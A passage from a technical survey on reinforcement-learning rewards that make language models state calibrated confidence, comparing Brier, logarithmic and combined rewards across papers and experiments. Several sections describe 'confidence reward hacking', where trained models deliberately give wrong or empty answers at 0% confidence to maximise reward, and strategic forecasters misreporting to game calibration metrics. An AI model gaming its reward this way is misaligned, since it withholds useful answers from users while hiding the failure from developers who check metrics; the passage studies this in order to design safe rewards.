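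The incentive to misreport can be even stronger if the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with events in blocks of three. The first happens if a fair coin lands heads, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%, but has some calibration error because the tosses rarely split evenly. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the toss. After heads, it says 50% for the second event, knowing that it won't happen. After tails, it says 50% for the third, knowing that it will. Each block then has one success and one failure at 50%, so the calibration error is exactly zero. A language model could do this only if it saw the grades of earlier answers before stating its next confidence.

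The average squared error over the batch doesn't have this problem, since it is just the Brier loss, but it doesn't measure calibration. Haghtalab and colleagues require a calibration measure to be *complete*, meaning that the average error of accurate probabilities goes to zero as the sample grows, and *sound*, meaning that the average error of wrong probabilities does not. Proper scoring rules are truthful and sound but not complete. The honest model in the example has a Brier loss of 0.16 however many questions it answers. A model that is always right but always states 60% has the same loss, so we can't tell from the loss alone which model is calibrated.

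Their own measure leaves out about half of the forecasts at random before computing a smoothed calibration error, so a strategic forecaster can't be sure which past errors it needs to cancel. The measure is complete and sound, but only approximately truthful, because an honest forecaster's expected error can exceed the lowest achievable expected error by up to a constant factor.

### The averaged two-bin calibration error

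Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is exactly truthful for a batch of answers with independent grades. They pick a cut u at random between 0 and 1 and put the answers into two bins, one with confidences below u and one with confidences of u or more. In each bin they add up the differences between confidence and grade and square the total. The measure is the average over all cuts. For n answers with confidences qᵢ and grades aᵢ,

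ATB = average over u of (1/n²) × [ (Σ over qᵢ < u of (qᵢ − aᵢ))² + (Σ over qᵢ ≥ u of (qᵢ − aᵢ))² ].

To see why honesty is optimal, fix a cut and look at one bin. The expected square of any random quantity is its mean squared plus its variance. The total in the bin has mean Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ). Its variance is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), because the variances of independent grades add up. The expected square is therefore

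(Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ))² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Across the two bins, the variance terms sum to the same amount however the model's confidences divide the answers, since each answer is in exactly one bin. The remaining terms are squares, and honest reports make them all zero, so no other reports can have a lower expected error.

Ordinary binned calibration error lacks this property even with squared gaps, because it divides each bin's squared total by the bin's size. A bin of ten answers therefore contributes as much sampling error as a bin of twenty. In the batch of ten hard and ten easy questions, the squared version of ECE has an expected value of 0.016 for the honest model and 0.008 for the constant 0.5. Without the division, both expected values are 0.008.

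That tie is possible because the batch is exactly half hard and half easy, so that the constant model's errors cancel. Hartline and colleagues prove that when the questions are random draws, honest reports are the only optimum. If each question is equally likely to be hard or easy, the formula gives these expected errors:

| Confidence on hard / easy questions | 1 answer | 20 answers | 1,000 answers |
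|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.0080 | 0.00016 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.0104 | 0.00217 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.00025 |

With a single answer, one bin is empty and the other contributes (q − a)², so the measure equals the Brier loss. With n answers, a calibrated model's expected error is its Brier loss divided by n, which approaches zero as n grows. The model at 0.3 and 0.7 is informative but slightly miscalibrated, so its expected error levels off at 0.002. In batches of more than 41 answers, the calibrated constant has a lower expected error than this model, even though it ranks below it under the Brier score.

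With a large batch, all calibrated models have almost the same error, and miscalibrated ones have a visibly larger error. The batch error therefore comes close to measuring calibration alone, which no per-sample reward can do. This is partly a drawback for training, because the advantage of telling hard questions from easy ones, 0.09/n in this example, becomes tiny compared with the penalty for miscalibration.

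The proof of truthfulness also depends on independent grades. Hartline and colleagues leave open whether an exactly truthful measure with the other desired properties exists when outcomes arrive in sequence. Qiao and Zhao (2025) study that setting in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*. They prove that if a measure gives a low error for predicting 50% on fair coin tosses and also limits how much users can lose by acting on the forecasts, a dishonest forecaster can in some cases get a far lower error than an honest one. The conflict largely disappears if a little random noise perturbs each event's probability.

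Grades can also fail to be independent in ordinary reinforcement learning, because several rollouts for the same question may give the same answer and therefore share a grade. Suppose two rollouts give the same answer, which has a 0.7 probability of being correct. If both state 70%, their expected two-bin error is 0.21. If one states 45% and the other 95%, the expected error falls to about 0.17, because many cuts now put them in separate bins, where their shared error no longer adds up before squaring. Under the Brier score, the same change raises the average loss from 0.21 to about 0.27. Honest confidence remains optimal under the Brier score even when grades are correlated, because the score is computed separately for each rollout.

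## What goes wrong when the model also chooses the answer?

An honest report has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p). This term didn't matter in the argument for honesty because the stated confidence can't change it, but the choice of answer can. In reinforcement learning, the same reward shapes the whole rollout, so the model learns which answers to write as well as what confidence to state. The loss is zero at both p = 1 and p = 0, so an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores as well as one that is certain to be right, given with full confidence.

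When the model's best answer to a hard question has probability p = 0.4 of being right, giving that answer with 40% confidence earns −0.24 on average under the Brier reward alone. If the model instead gives an obviously wrong answer, such as "banana", with 0% confidence, it earns exactly 0, the highest possible reward. An answer that is certain to be right also earns 0 at 100% confidence, but an honest attempt earns less on average whenever the model is unsure. The logarithmic reward has the same flaw, giving 0 in both certain cases and about −0.67 on average for the honest attempt at p = 0.4.

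*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavior *confidence reward hacking*. The model gives a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0 because this gets a higher reward than an honest attempt. Abstaining gets the same reward if the grader marks it wrong. The confidence is accurate, since "banana" does have a 0% chance of being right. A model that does this on every question is perfectly calibrated but never gives a useful answer.

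Damani and colleagues produced such a model by taking one already trained for correctness, with 63% accuracy on HotpotQA, and continuing its training with the Brier reward alone. Accuracy fell to zero as the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. Its ECE and Brier loss were both 0.00, so a developer who checked only those two metrics would have missed the failure. When the researchers applied the reward only to the text after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62%. With that restriction, the calibration reward no longer influences what the model answers, so the answer is again fixed, as in the earlier sections.

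### Adding a reward for correctness

Damani and colleagues' main proposal leaves the whole rollout open to training and changes the reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays a − (q − a)², the correctness reward minus the Brier loss. An answer with success probability p and stated confidence q then earns on average

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

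When the report is honest, the second term is zero, leaving p², which increases with p from 0 to 1. The attempt at p = 0.4 now earns 0.16, while "banana" at 0% still earns 0.

The theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's probability of being correct. If every answer is paired with that confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing that answer and stating its true probability of being correct.

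The same formula, 2qa − q², appeared earlier as the total payoff to users with uniformly spread thresholds. The plain Brier reward is that total minus a, so it deducts one point for every correct answer. This deduction is harmless when the answer is fixed, but a model that chooses its answers can avoid it by answering incorrectly.

RLCR's incentive to be right is rather weak on hard questions. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the honest reward, compared with 0.1 under the correctness reward. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19, again compared with 0.1. So RLCR gives less reward than ordinary training for starting to solve a hard problem, and more for becoming fully reliable on an easy one.

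The second part of the theorem also compares only honest reports. The average reward, p² − (q − p)², is negative whenever q is more than twice p. A model that reports 90% confidence in answers with p = 0.4 earns −0.09 on average, less than the 0 it would get for answering "banana" with 0% confidence. Models often start out overconfident, so early in training a wrong answer at 0% confidence can earn more than the model's current attempts, even under RLCR. Keeping those attempts and lowering the confidence to 40% would earn more than either, but the theorem guarantees only that this is the better result, not that training will reach it.

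### Right must never pay less than wrong

Tan and colleagues ask which rewards are safe from hacking in general. Let the reward be f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where both may depend on the stated confidence in any smooth way. This covers more than a fixed correctness bonus plus a score. An honest report earns

p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p)

on average, and a reward is safe if this never falls as p rises. Its slope is

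f(p) − g(p) + [p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p)].

The bracketed term is the effect of changing the stated confidence q while the answer stays the same. Under a proper rule, the honest report maximizes the expected reward, so a small change in q has no effect to first order and the term is zero. The slope is therefore f(p) − g(p).

The tangent-line picture gives the same result. The expected reward for honest confidence is a convex curve in p, and the tangent for confidence q runs from g(q) at p = 0 to f(q) at p = 1, so its slope is f(q) − g(q). When the answer was fixed, p was fixed too, and the model could choose only the tangent. Now it can also lower p by spoiling its answer, and it will do so if the curve is higher at a smaller p.

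The condition for safety is therefore that being right never pays less than being wrong at the same confidence. Since the slope of a convex curve never decreases, checking the lowest confidence is enough. If a right answer at a confidence near 0 earns at least as much as a wrong answer there, the condition holds everywhere else too. Tan and colleagues prove that, for smooth rewards, properness and this one inequality are necessary and sufficient. (The correctness reward passes, but only in a weak sense, because it is safe from hacking without rewarding honest confidence.)

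Proper scores alone fail this condition because they give a lower reward when the outcome is one the model called unlikely. Under the Brier reward, a right answer labeled "10%" earns −0.81 and a wrong one earns −0.01. This judges the label sensibly, but it rewards a model with low confidence for making sure its answer is wrong. A correctness reward must be large enough to cover the biggest such gap.

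For a reward of λa minus a proper loss, Damani and colleagues show in their proof the equivalent requirement that, at every confidence q, the loss when right exceeds the loss when wrong by at most λ. For the Brier loss, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which reaches its maximum of 1 at q = 0, so a correctness reward of λ = 1 is exactly enough. For the logarithmic loss, the difference is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite correctness reward is enough.

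Damani and colleagues summarize this by saying that the scoring rule should be bounded. Boundedness alone does not make a reward safe, since doubling the Brier loss keeps it bounded but raises the largest advantage of wrong answers over right ones to 2. Boundedness is also not strictly necessary. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The penalty for a confident error is unlimited, yet f(q) − g(q) = −ln(1 − q) is never negative, so spoiling an answer never increases the reward. Only the advantage of wrong answers over right ones needs a limit, and the correctness reward has to be at least as large as that limit.

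Tan and colleagues also connect the condition to users who can decline an answer. Averaging the payoffs in Kalai and colleagues' penalty scheme over any smooth spread of thresholds gives a safe reward, provided the average is finite. Conversely, every safe reward is such an average plus a constant for right answers and a constant for wrong answers, where the constant for right answers is at least as large. At a confidence near 0, almost every user declines the answer, so its correctness makes almost no difference to them. At higher confidences, the users who accept the answer are better off if it is right, so no group of users in the average benefits from a spoiled answer.

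### How much weight calibration can carry

A developer who wants to put more weight on calibration might multiply the Brier loss by k before subtracting it from the correctness reward. The expected reward for honest confidence is then p − kp(1 − p), with slope 1 − k + 2kp, which is negative near p = 0 whenever k is above 1. RLCR uses k = 1, so it is at the limit. With any more weight on calibration, there is a range of hard questions on which the model earns more by giving a surely wrong answer with zero confidence than by trying.

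At k = 2, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right has an expected reward of 2p² − p. This is 0 at p = 0 and p = 0.5, and negative in between, with a minimum of −0.125 at p = 0.25. An answer with less than an even chance of being right therefore scores less than answering "banana" with 0% confidence. In general, the break-even probability is 1 − 1/k, so at k = 4 the model would score higher by discarding even an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

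Between p = 0.25 and p = 0.5 the slope is positive, so making the answer slightly better raises the reward, though discarding it would raise the reward more. Training could go either way, depending on which alternatives the model happens to sample. Because the curve is convex, an honestly labeled answer that the model has partly spoiled never earns more than the higher of the rewards for giving its best answer and for discarding that answer entirely.

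This problem is harder to fix with the logarithmic score. With a correctness reward of 1 and the logarithmic score at full weight, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This falls until p is about 0.27 and returns to zero only at about 0.65, so even an answer with a 60% chance of being right isn't worth giving. Reducing the score's weight narrows the range of p where the expected reward is negative, but never eliminates it as long as the model can state confidences arbitrarily close to 0.

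Tan and colleagues keep wrong answers from earning more than right ones by limiting the confidence and giving the logarithmic score a smaller weight. Their models write a whole number from 0 to 100, which the training program converts to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. With the score multiplied by 1/ln 202, about 0.19, a right answer at the lowest confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong one earns slightly less than 0. A right answer therefore earns more than a wrong one at every confidence the model can state. The limit keeps every reward finite, but it would not have been enough alone. At full weight, a right answer at the lowest confidence earns about −4.3 and a wrong one about −0.005.

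| Reward | Honest attempt earns | A wrong answer at the lowest confidence pays better if p is |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | never |
| Brier only | p² − p | anything between 0 and 1 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | p² | never |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 2p² − p | below 0.5 |
| Correctness + log | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | below about 0.65 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log, limited confidence | p + 0.19 × [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] | never |

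Some developers may want a model to give up on doubtful questions, for example where a wrong answer would spread falsehoods. Tan and colleagues describe how to shift a safe reward so that its curve turns upward at a chosen probability. The model should start answering at the break-even probability, which for rewards based on the Brier score is twice the turning point, as with 0.25 and 0.5 above. To make a model give up below 30%, a developer would put the turning point at 15%, or equivalently set k to about 1.43.

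### Hacking in trained models

Tan and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen 2.5 (3B), Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B), to answer questions and state their confidence. They trained the Qwen models with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, and Gemma with a related algorithm, DAPO, for stability. The questions came from two mathematics collections, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and from HotpotQA, which they used both intact and with two source paragraphs removed at random. If a removed paragraph contained necessary facts, the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

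Only the smallest Qwen model went through all four data sets. Here is its accuracy, in percent, on some of the difficulty levels:

| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4 | 32.3 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
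| Log only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 95.3 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + log | 93.9 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness + Brier | 95.3 | 31.2 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 95.0 | 31.4 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |

Without a correctness reward, the model stopped answering any questions correctly, even easy BigMath problems that it could otherwise solve 95% of the time. The modified HotpotQA results give the clearest sign of selective hacking. Doubling the Brier loss eliminated about a sixth of the model's correct answers on easy questions but more than half on hard ones. The logarithmic score, which has a higher break-even probability, eliminated more correct answers at every level of difficulty. By the last step of training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

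Selective hacking of this kind is easy to miss. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy may rise during training even as the model sacrifices accuracy on some questions, because gains on the rest can outweigh the loss. Breaking accuracy down by difficulty, as they did, is a simple way to check for this.

The break-even probabilities predict the direction of these results much better than their size. On DeepMath, both hackable combined rewards drove accuracy to zero, even though a model trained for correctness gets 53% of the easy problems right and presumably has a better than even chance on many of them. Initial overconfidence may partly explain this. With the doubled Brier loss, an answer with p = 0.55 earns 0.055 on average if the model states 55% confidence, but −0.265 if it states 95%. If the model learns to give up before it learns to lower its confidence, it soon stops making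 the honest attempts that could have led it to the higher reward.

On BigMath, the doubled Brier loss did almost no harm, even on hard problems with an average accuracy of 32%. On intact HotpotQA, accuracy was 65.1% with the doubled Brier loss and 64.7% with the full-weight logarithmic score, compared to 65.7% with correctness alone. But accuracy isn't a very sensitive test for hacking, because a model that can identify answers with a 2% chance of being right can discard a hundred of them and lose only about two correct answers. Unchanged accuracy therefore rules out only hacking that discards many correct answers, so the rate of abstention is a useful second check. For the reduced logarithmic score, both accuracy and abstentions stayed near normal. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

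Damani and colleagues had found a similar contrast when the reward was correctness plus the full logarithmic score. In an artificial task, a model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or could write −1 with confidence 0. The model trained with the logarithmic score wrote −1 nearly every time and had an accuracy of zero, while the one trained with the Brier score reached 34.4%. This is expected from the logarithmic version's break-even point of 0.65. If all distributions over the five options are equally likely, the chance of a sixth identical draw after five is only 60%, so every prediction in the task has a lower expected reward than writing −1.

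On HotpotQA, however, Damani and colleagues' logarithmic version kept an accuracy of 59.5%, against 62.1% for RLCR, and they saw no sign of hacking. They had trained it on questions with some of the needed paragraphs removed, much like those on which Tan and colleagues' model lost most of its accuracy. But Damani and colleagues' model was larger, with 7 billion parameters, and the 59.5% comes from questions with all the needed paragraphs in place, where a model gains least by giving up. They suspect that hacking depends on both the data and the size of the model, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these effects.

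The safe rewards mostly kept accuracy close to that of correctness alone, including several that Tan and colleagues designed to lean toward over- or underconfidence. The exception for the smallest Qwen model was the reward with the unlimited penalty for confident errors, which gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 33%, against 53% for correctness alone. Spoiling an answer never increases this reward, so hacking in the strict sense can't explain the loss, but weak incentives might. At p = 0.4, the expected reward for honest confidence rises with p at a rate of about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for RLCR and 1 for correctness alone, and the difference from correctness alone is larger on harder problems. A safe reward guarantees that trying harder never lowers the best available reward, but the gain may still be too small for training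 to exploit.

### Experts who recommend and predict

Economists and computer scientists studied a similar problem well before anyone trained language models this way. A decision maker asks an expert how likely each available action is to succeed, takes one, and sees only its result. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) uses a model by Chen and Kash to explain why an ordinary proper score doesn't make the expert truthful here. The forecast influences which action the decision maker takes, and therefore which part of the forecast anyone can check.

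Suppose two treatments have success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and the decision maker always picks the one with the higher forecast. Under the Brier reward, an expert who reports both probabilities honestly earns −0.24 on average, because the decision maker picks the first treatment. If the expert instead reports 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second, the decision maker picks the second and the expert earns −0.09 on average. The false forecast is never tested because nobody tries the first treatment. A language model exploits the same weakness when it replaces its best answer with "banana".

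*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) reports a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule meets even a slightly weakened standard of strict properness when the decision maker always takes the action with the highest forecast. A symmetric rule, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, gives the same reward for a forecast of 70% on a success as for 30% on a failure. If f(q) is the reward for a success at forecast q and g(q) is the reward for a failure, then f(q) = g(1 − q). This is a problem because g falls as q rises under a strictly proper rule. For any q below one half, g(1 − q) is therefore less than g(q), so a success earns a lower reward than a failure. Adding a reward for correctness makes the rule asymmetric.

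The other result, due to Chen and Kash, is that strict properness over all the forecasts requires the decision maker to choose at random, giving every action some chance. Each forecast then has a chance of being tested. RLCR doesn't need this randomness because the model states only one probability, for the answer it gives, and that probability is always graded. The drawback is that the reward provides no information about how likely the model thinks its other candidate answers are.

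A language model is closer to an expert who recommends one action and predicts only whether that action will succeed. Oesterheld and Conitzer have studied rules for this case, called *decision scoring rules*. When outcomes are yes-or-no and rewards are smooth, such a rule needs the inequality between f and g in addition to properness. *Beyond Self-Resolution* also describes a score for the recommendation alone, equal to the value the recommended action turns out to have. For a question with a checkable answer, this score is the correctness reward. RLCR can be seen as adding a score for the recommendation to a score for the forecast, with the recommendation score large enough that the forecast score never gives the model an incentive to make a worse recommendation.

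*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that pay experts so that they forecast truthfully even when they would like to steer the decision in their own favor. RLCR, by contrast, deliberately makes the model's reward depend on which answer it submits. This is safe because the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right, which is also the answer the user wants.

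The oldest related work that Tan and colleagues discuss is a 1966 paper on test scoring by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. According to Tan and colleagues, its method lets the respondent give several answers with a probability for each, and adds a fixed bonus if the correct answer is among them. The paper also contains a truncated logarithmic score, much like the one with limited confidence above. Its general formula for f and g ensures honest probabilities but does not ensure that right answers score at least as high as wrong ones, a condition that Tan and colleagues add.

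Asking the model for several answers would also avoid the decision maker's problem of seeing only one result. A training program that holds the reference answer can grade every candidate the model lists, so a false probability for a rejected candidate would lower the model's expected reward. But Damani and colleagues note that listing and scoring all possible answers is generally impractical when a model can write almost anything.

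## What have reinforcement-learning experiments found?

In most experiments, scoring-rule rewards greatly reduced overconfidence on questions similar to the training questions. The results are more mixed on whether the improvement extends to other kinds of question and whether the rewards reduce accuracy.

### RLCR on HotpotQA and mathematics

Damani and colleagues ran the widest set of comparisons, using RLCR, their method of combining a correctness reward with the Brier score. They used GRPO to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, only one in another third and neither in the rest, so low confidence was warranted for many answers. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty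 and then a confidence. They trained another copy on the correctness reward alone and asked it for a confidence only during testing.

Training raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0% with the correctness reward and to 62.1% with RLCR. The table compares the models' confidences on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions that they had not trained on.

| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | Brier loss | ECE | Six other sets: AUROC | Brier loss | ECE |
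|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier (log loss) | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier (Brier loss) | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

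The model trained for correctness alone, in the second row, probably wrote something close to 100% after almost every answer. A model that is right 63% of the time and always writes "100%" has an ECE of 0.37, a Brier loss of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which are exactly the HotpotQA figures in that row.

Most of RLCR's advantage on HotpotQA comes from avoiding overconfidence. Stating 63% confidence in every answer would cut the Brier loss from 0.37 to 0.23, and RLCR's loss is 0.21. The remaining improvement comes from telling right answers from wrong ones, which RLCR does only moderately well.

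The separate classifiers are a strong baseline. Each is another 7-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the first model's solution, then predicts whether the answer is right. Using one requires training and running two large models, whereas RLCR needs only one. On HotpotQA, the classifiers perform nearly as well as RLCR.

In mathematics, the two classifiers do slightly better than RLCR. Damani and colleagues trained new models on 15,000 problems from Big-Math and tested them on Big-Math, GSM8K and MATH-500. The correctness reward gave an accuracy of 72.9% and an ECE of 0.26, while RLCR gave 72.7% and 0.10. Both classifiers also had an ECE of 0.10, but they ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR.

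RLCR caught up with the classifiers only after a short supervised warm-up. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, analyzed the uncertainty in 500 of the base model's solutions, and the base model learned to imitate these analyses before reinforcement learning began. AUROC rose to 0.78, ECE fell to 0.08, and accuracy was 72.2%.

### The reward matters more than the written analysis

RLCR differs from ordinary training by changing the reward and having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. To separate the effects of these changes, Damani and colleagues tested the RLCR model with instructions to skip the analysis, and the correctness-only model with instructions to write one.

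| Model and instructions | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | Tokens per response | ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, no analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 | 0.26 |
| Correctness only, with analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only, no analysis | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 | 0.46 |

Asking the correctness-only model to reflect on its uncertainty barely helped on HotpotQA, lowering its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model kept most of its advantage when it skipped the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long. A developer who wants short responses could therefore leave out the analysis and lose fairly little calibration. But the RLCR model had written analyses throughout training, so the result doesn't show how well RLCR would work if the model never wrote them.

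### Questions unlike the training questions

The six other sets cover trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and mathematics. Training for correctness on HotpotQA worsened calibration on them, raising ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. RLCR lowered ECE to 0.21 and was slightly more accurate than the correctness reward, at 56.2% compared with 53.9%.

An ECE of 0.21 is still high. A model that always states 80% confidence and is right 59% of the time would have the same ECE. Damani and colleagues also describe the calibration error on unfamiliar questions as often high in absolute terms.

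The models trained on mathematics transferred less well. Across five unfamiliar question sets, ECE was 0.49 with the correctness reward and 0.25 with RLCR. RLCR's Brier loss on these sets was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always giving a confidence of 50%.

The warm-up also improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, lowering ECE to 0.18, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 47.8% for the untrained model. Damani and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow set of examples overwrites other abilities. Accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, so testing only on mathematics would not have revealed the drop.

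The RLCR paper suggests three possible reasons why RLCR might transfer better than a classifier: the model reasons in writing, its confidence estimates have to keep up with its changing accuracy during training, and it uses the same internal representations to solve the problem and judge the solution. Leaving out the written analysis raised ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.21 to 0.26, which gives some support to the first reason. Even without the analysis, RLCR was far better calibrated than the correctness-only model.

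### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues claim "no loss in accuracy" in the abstract of their 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) paper. The accuracy they report fell only slightly, by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained on mathematics lost 1.6 points, while the one trained on HotpotQA gained 2.3.

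Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger loss when they repeated RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, the newer Qwen3-8B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They trained all three on Big-Math and, in a separate run, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. Each cell in the table lists the results for the correctness reward, RLCR, and their own method, RL-ARC, in that order.

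| Model and training data | Accuracy, similar questions (%) | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions (%) | ECE, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9 / 54.8 / 56.5 | 0.40 / 0.22 / 0.18 | 47.6 / 46.0 / 47.3 | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6 / 66.0 / 66.1 | 0.32 / 0.16 / 0.15 | 47.2 / 51.0 / 51.6 | 0.48 / 0.22 / 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5 / 52.1 / 56.7 | 0.35 / 0.29 / 0.25 | 40.5 / 42.1 / 43.3 | 0.53 / 0.28 / 0.19 |
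| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3 / 54.7 / 55.1 | 0.43 / 0.07 / 0.06 | 39.5 / 43.6 / 45.4 | 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.16 |

RLCR improved calibration in every row, which supports that part of the original result. On questions like those in training, it lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 7.4 points, with the largest loss on the Llama model. On unfamiliar questions, accuracy rose in three of the four rows. The loss of accuracy therefore seems real but uneven.

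The two groups' results for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics differ by nearly two points, even though both trained it on problems from Big-Math. Lee and Lee's test also included three sets of competition problems. RLCR gives little reward for small improvements on hard problems, which might explain a larger loss there, but the groups' training runs may also have differed.

In RL-ARC, the model reports a second number, r, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. The reward is RLCR's minus a multiple of (q − r)² if the answer is right, or a multiple of r² if it is wrong. This is meant to make the model very confident in an answer only when it is also confident in its reasoning. In every row, RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR and recovered some of the lost accuracy, though it still scored 0.3 to 2.8 points below the correctness reward on familiar questions.

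The new reward is no longer strictly proper, however. Suppose both penalties have the same weight λ. For a given q, the model does best to set r = pq, and the two penalties then cost it λp(1 − p)q² on average. Taking this into account, its best stated confidence is

q = p / (1 + λp(1 − p)),

which is below p for every uncertain answer. With λ = 1, an answer with an even chance of being right should get a confidence of 40%. This built-in underconfidence could offset overconfidence on unfamiliar questions, but it would make a perfectly trained model less honest.

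This can't be the whole explanation for RL-ARC's better calibration. Lee and Lee also tried the penalty for wrong answers by itself, which leaves q = p as the best report because the model can avoid the penalty by setting r to zero. That version had the lowest ECE on unfamiliar questions, 0.15, against 0.16 with both penalties and 0.20 with neither. Perhaps a model that learns to write lower numbers for its reasoning starts to do the same for its answers.

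### Training only the confidence

Another way to protect accuracy is to train only the model's stated confidence, not its answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) has the model write an answer first, then treats that answer as part of the prompt. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the reward, a logarithmic score with its extreme values clipped, applies only to this number. Because the answer is fixed, no correctness reward is needed.

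In one experiment, researchers used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Before training, the model mostly stated confidences of 8 or above. After training, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

The strongest alternative was again a separate predictor, a probe trained on the model's internal activations. Its ECE was slightly lower than Rewarding Doubt's (0.019 against 0.023), but its AUROC was 0.82. On four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the probe always had the lower ECE, sometimes by a wide margin (0.02 against 0.15 on Qwen-2.5-3B). Rewarding Doubt had the higher AUROC on three of them and about the same AUROC on the fourth. However, the two methods were judging different answers. On Qwen-2.5-3B,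 accuracy was 25% in the probe's test and 42% in Rewarding Doubt's, which makes the gap in ECE hard to interpret.

Transfer to other datasets was also mixed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, training on trivia lowered ECE from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.28 before training and 0.29 after, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The probe did worse than Rewarding Doubt on both datasets, with an ECE of 0.48 on CommonsenseQA.

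Supervised training can also apply a proper score to the confidence alone. The loss in Li and colleagues' ConfTuner, described earlier, gives a direct training signal without sampling different confidences. They trained three models on HotpotQA:

| Model | HotpotQA ECE, before and after | Average ECE on four other sets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
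| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

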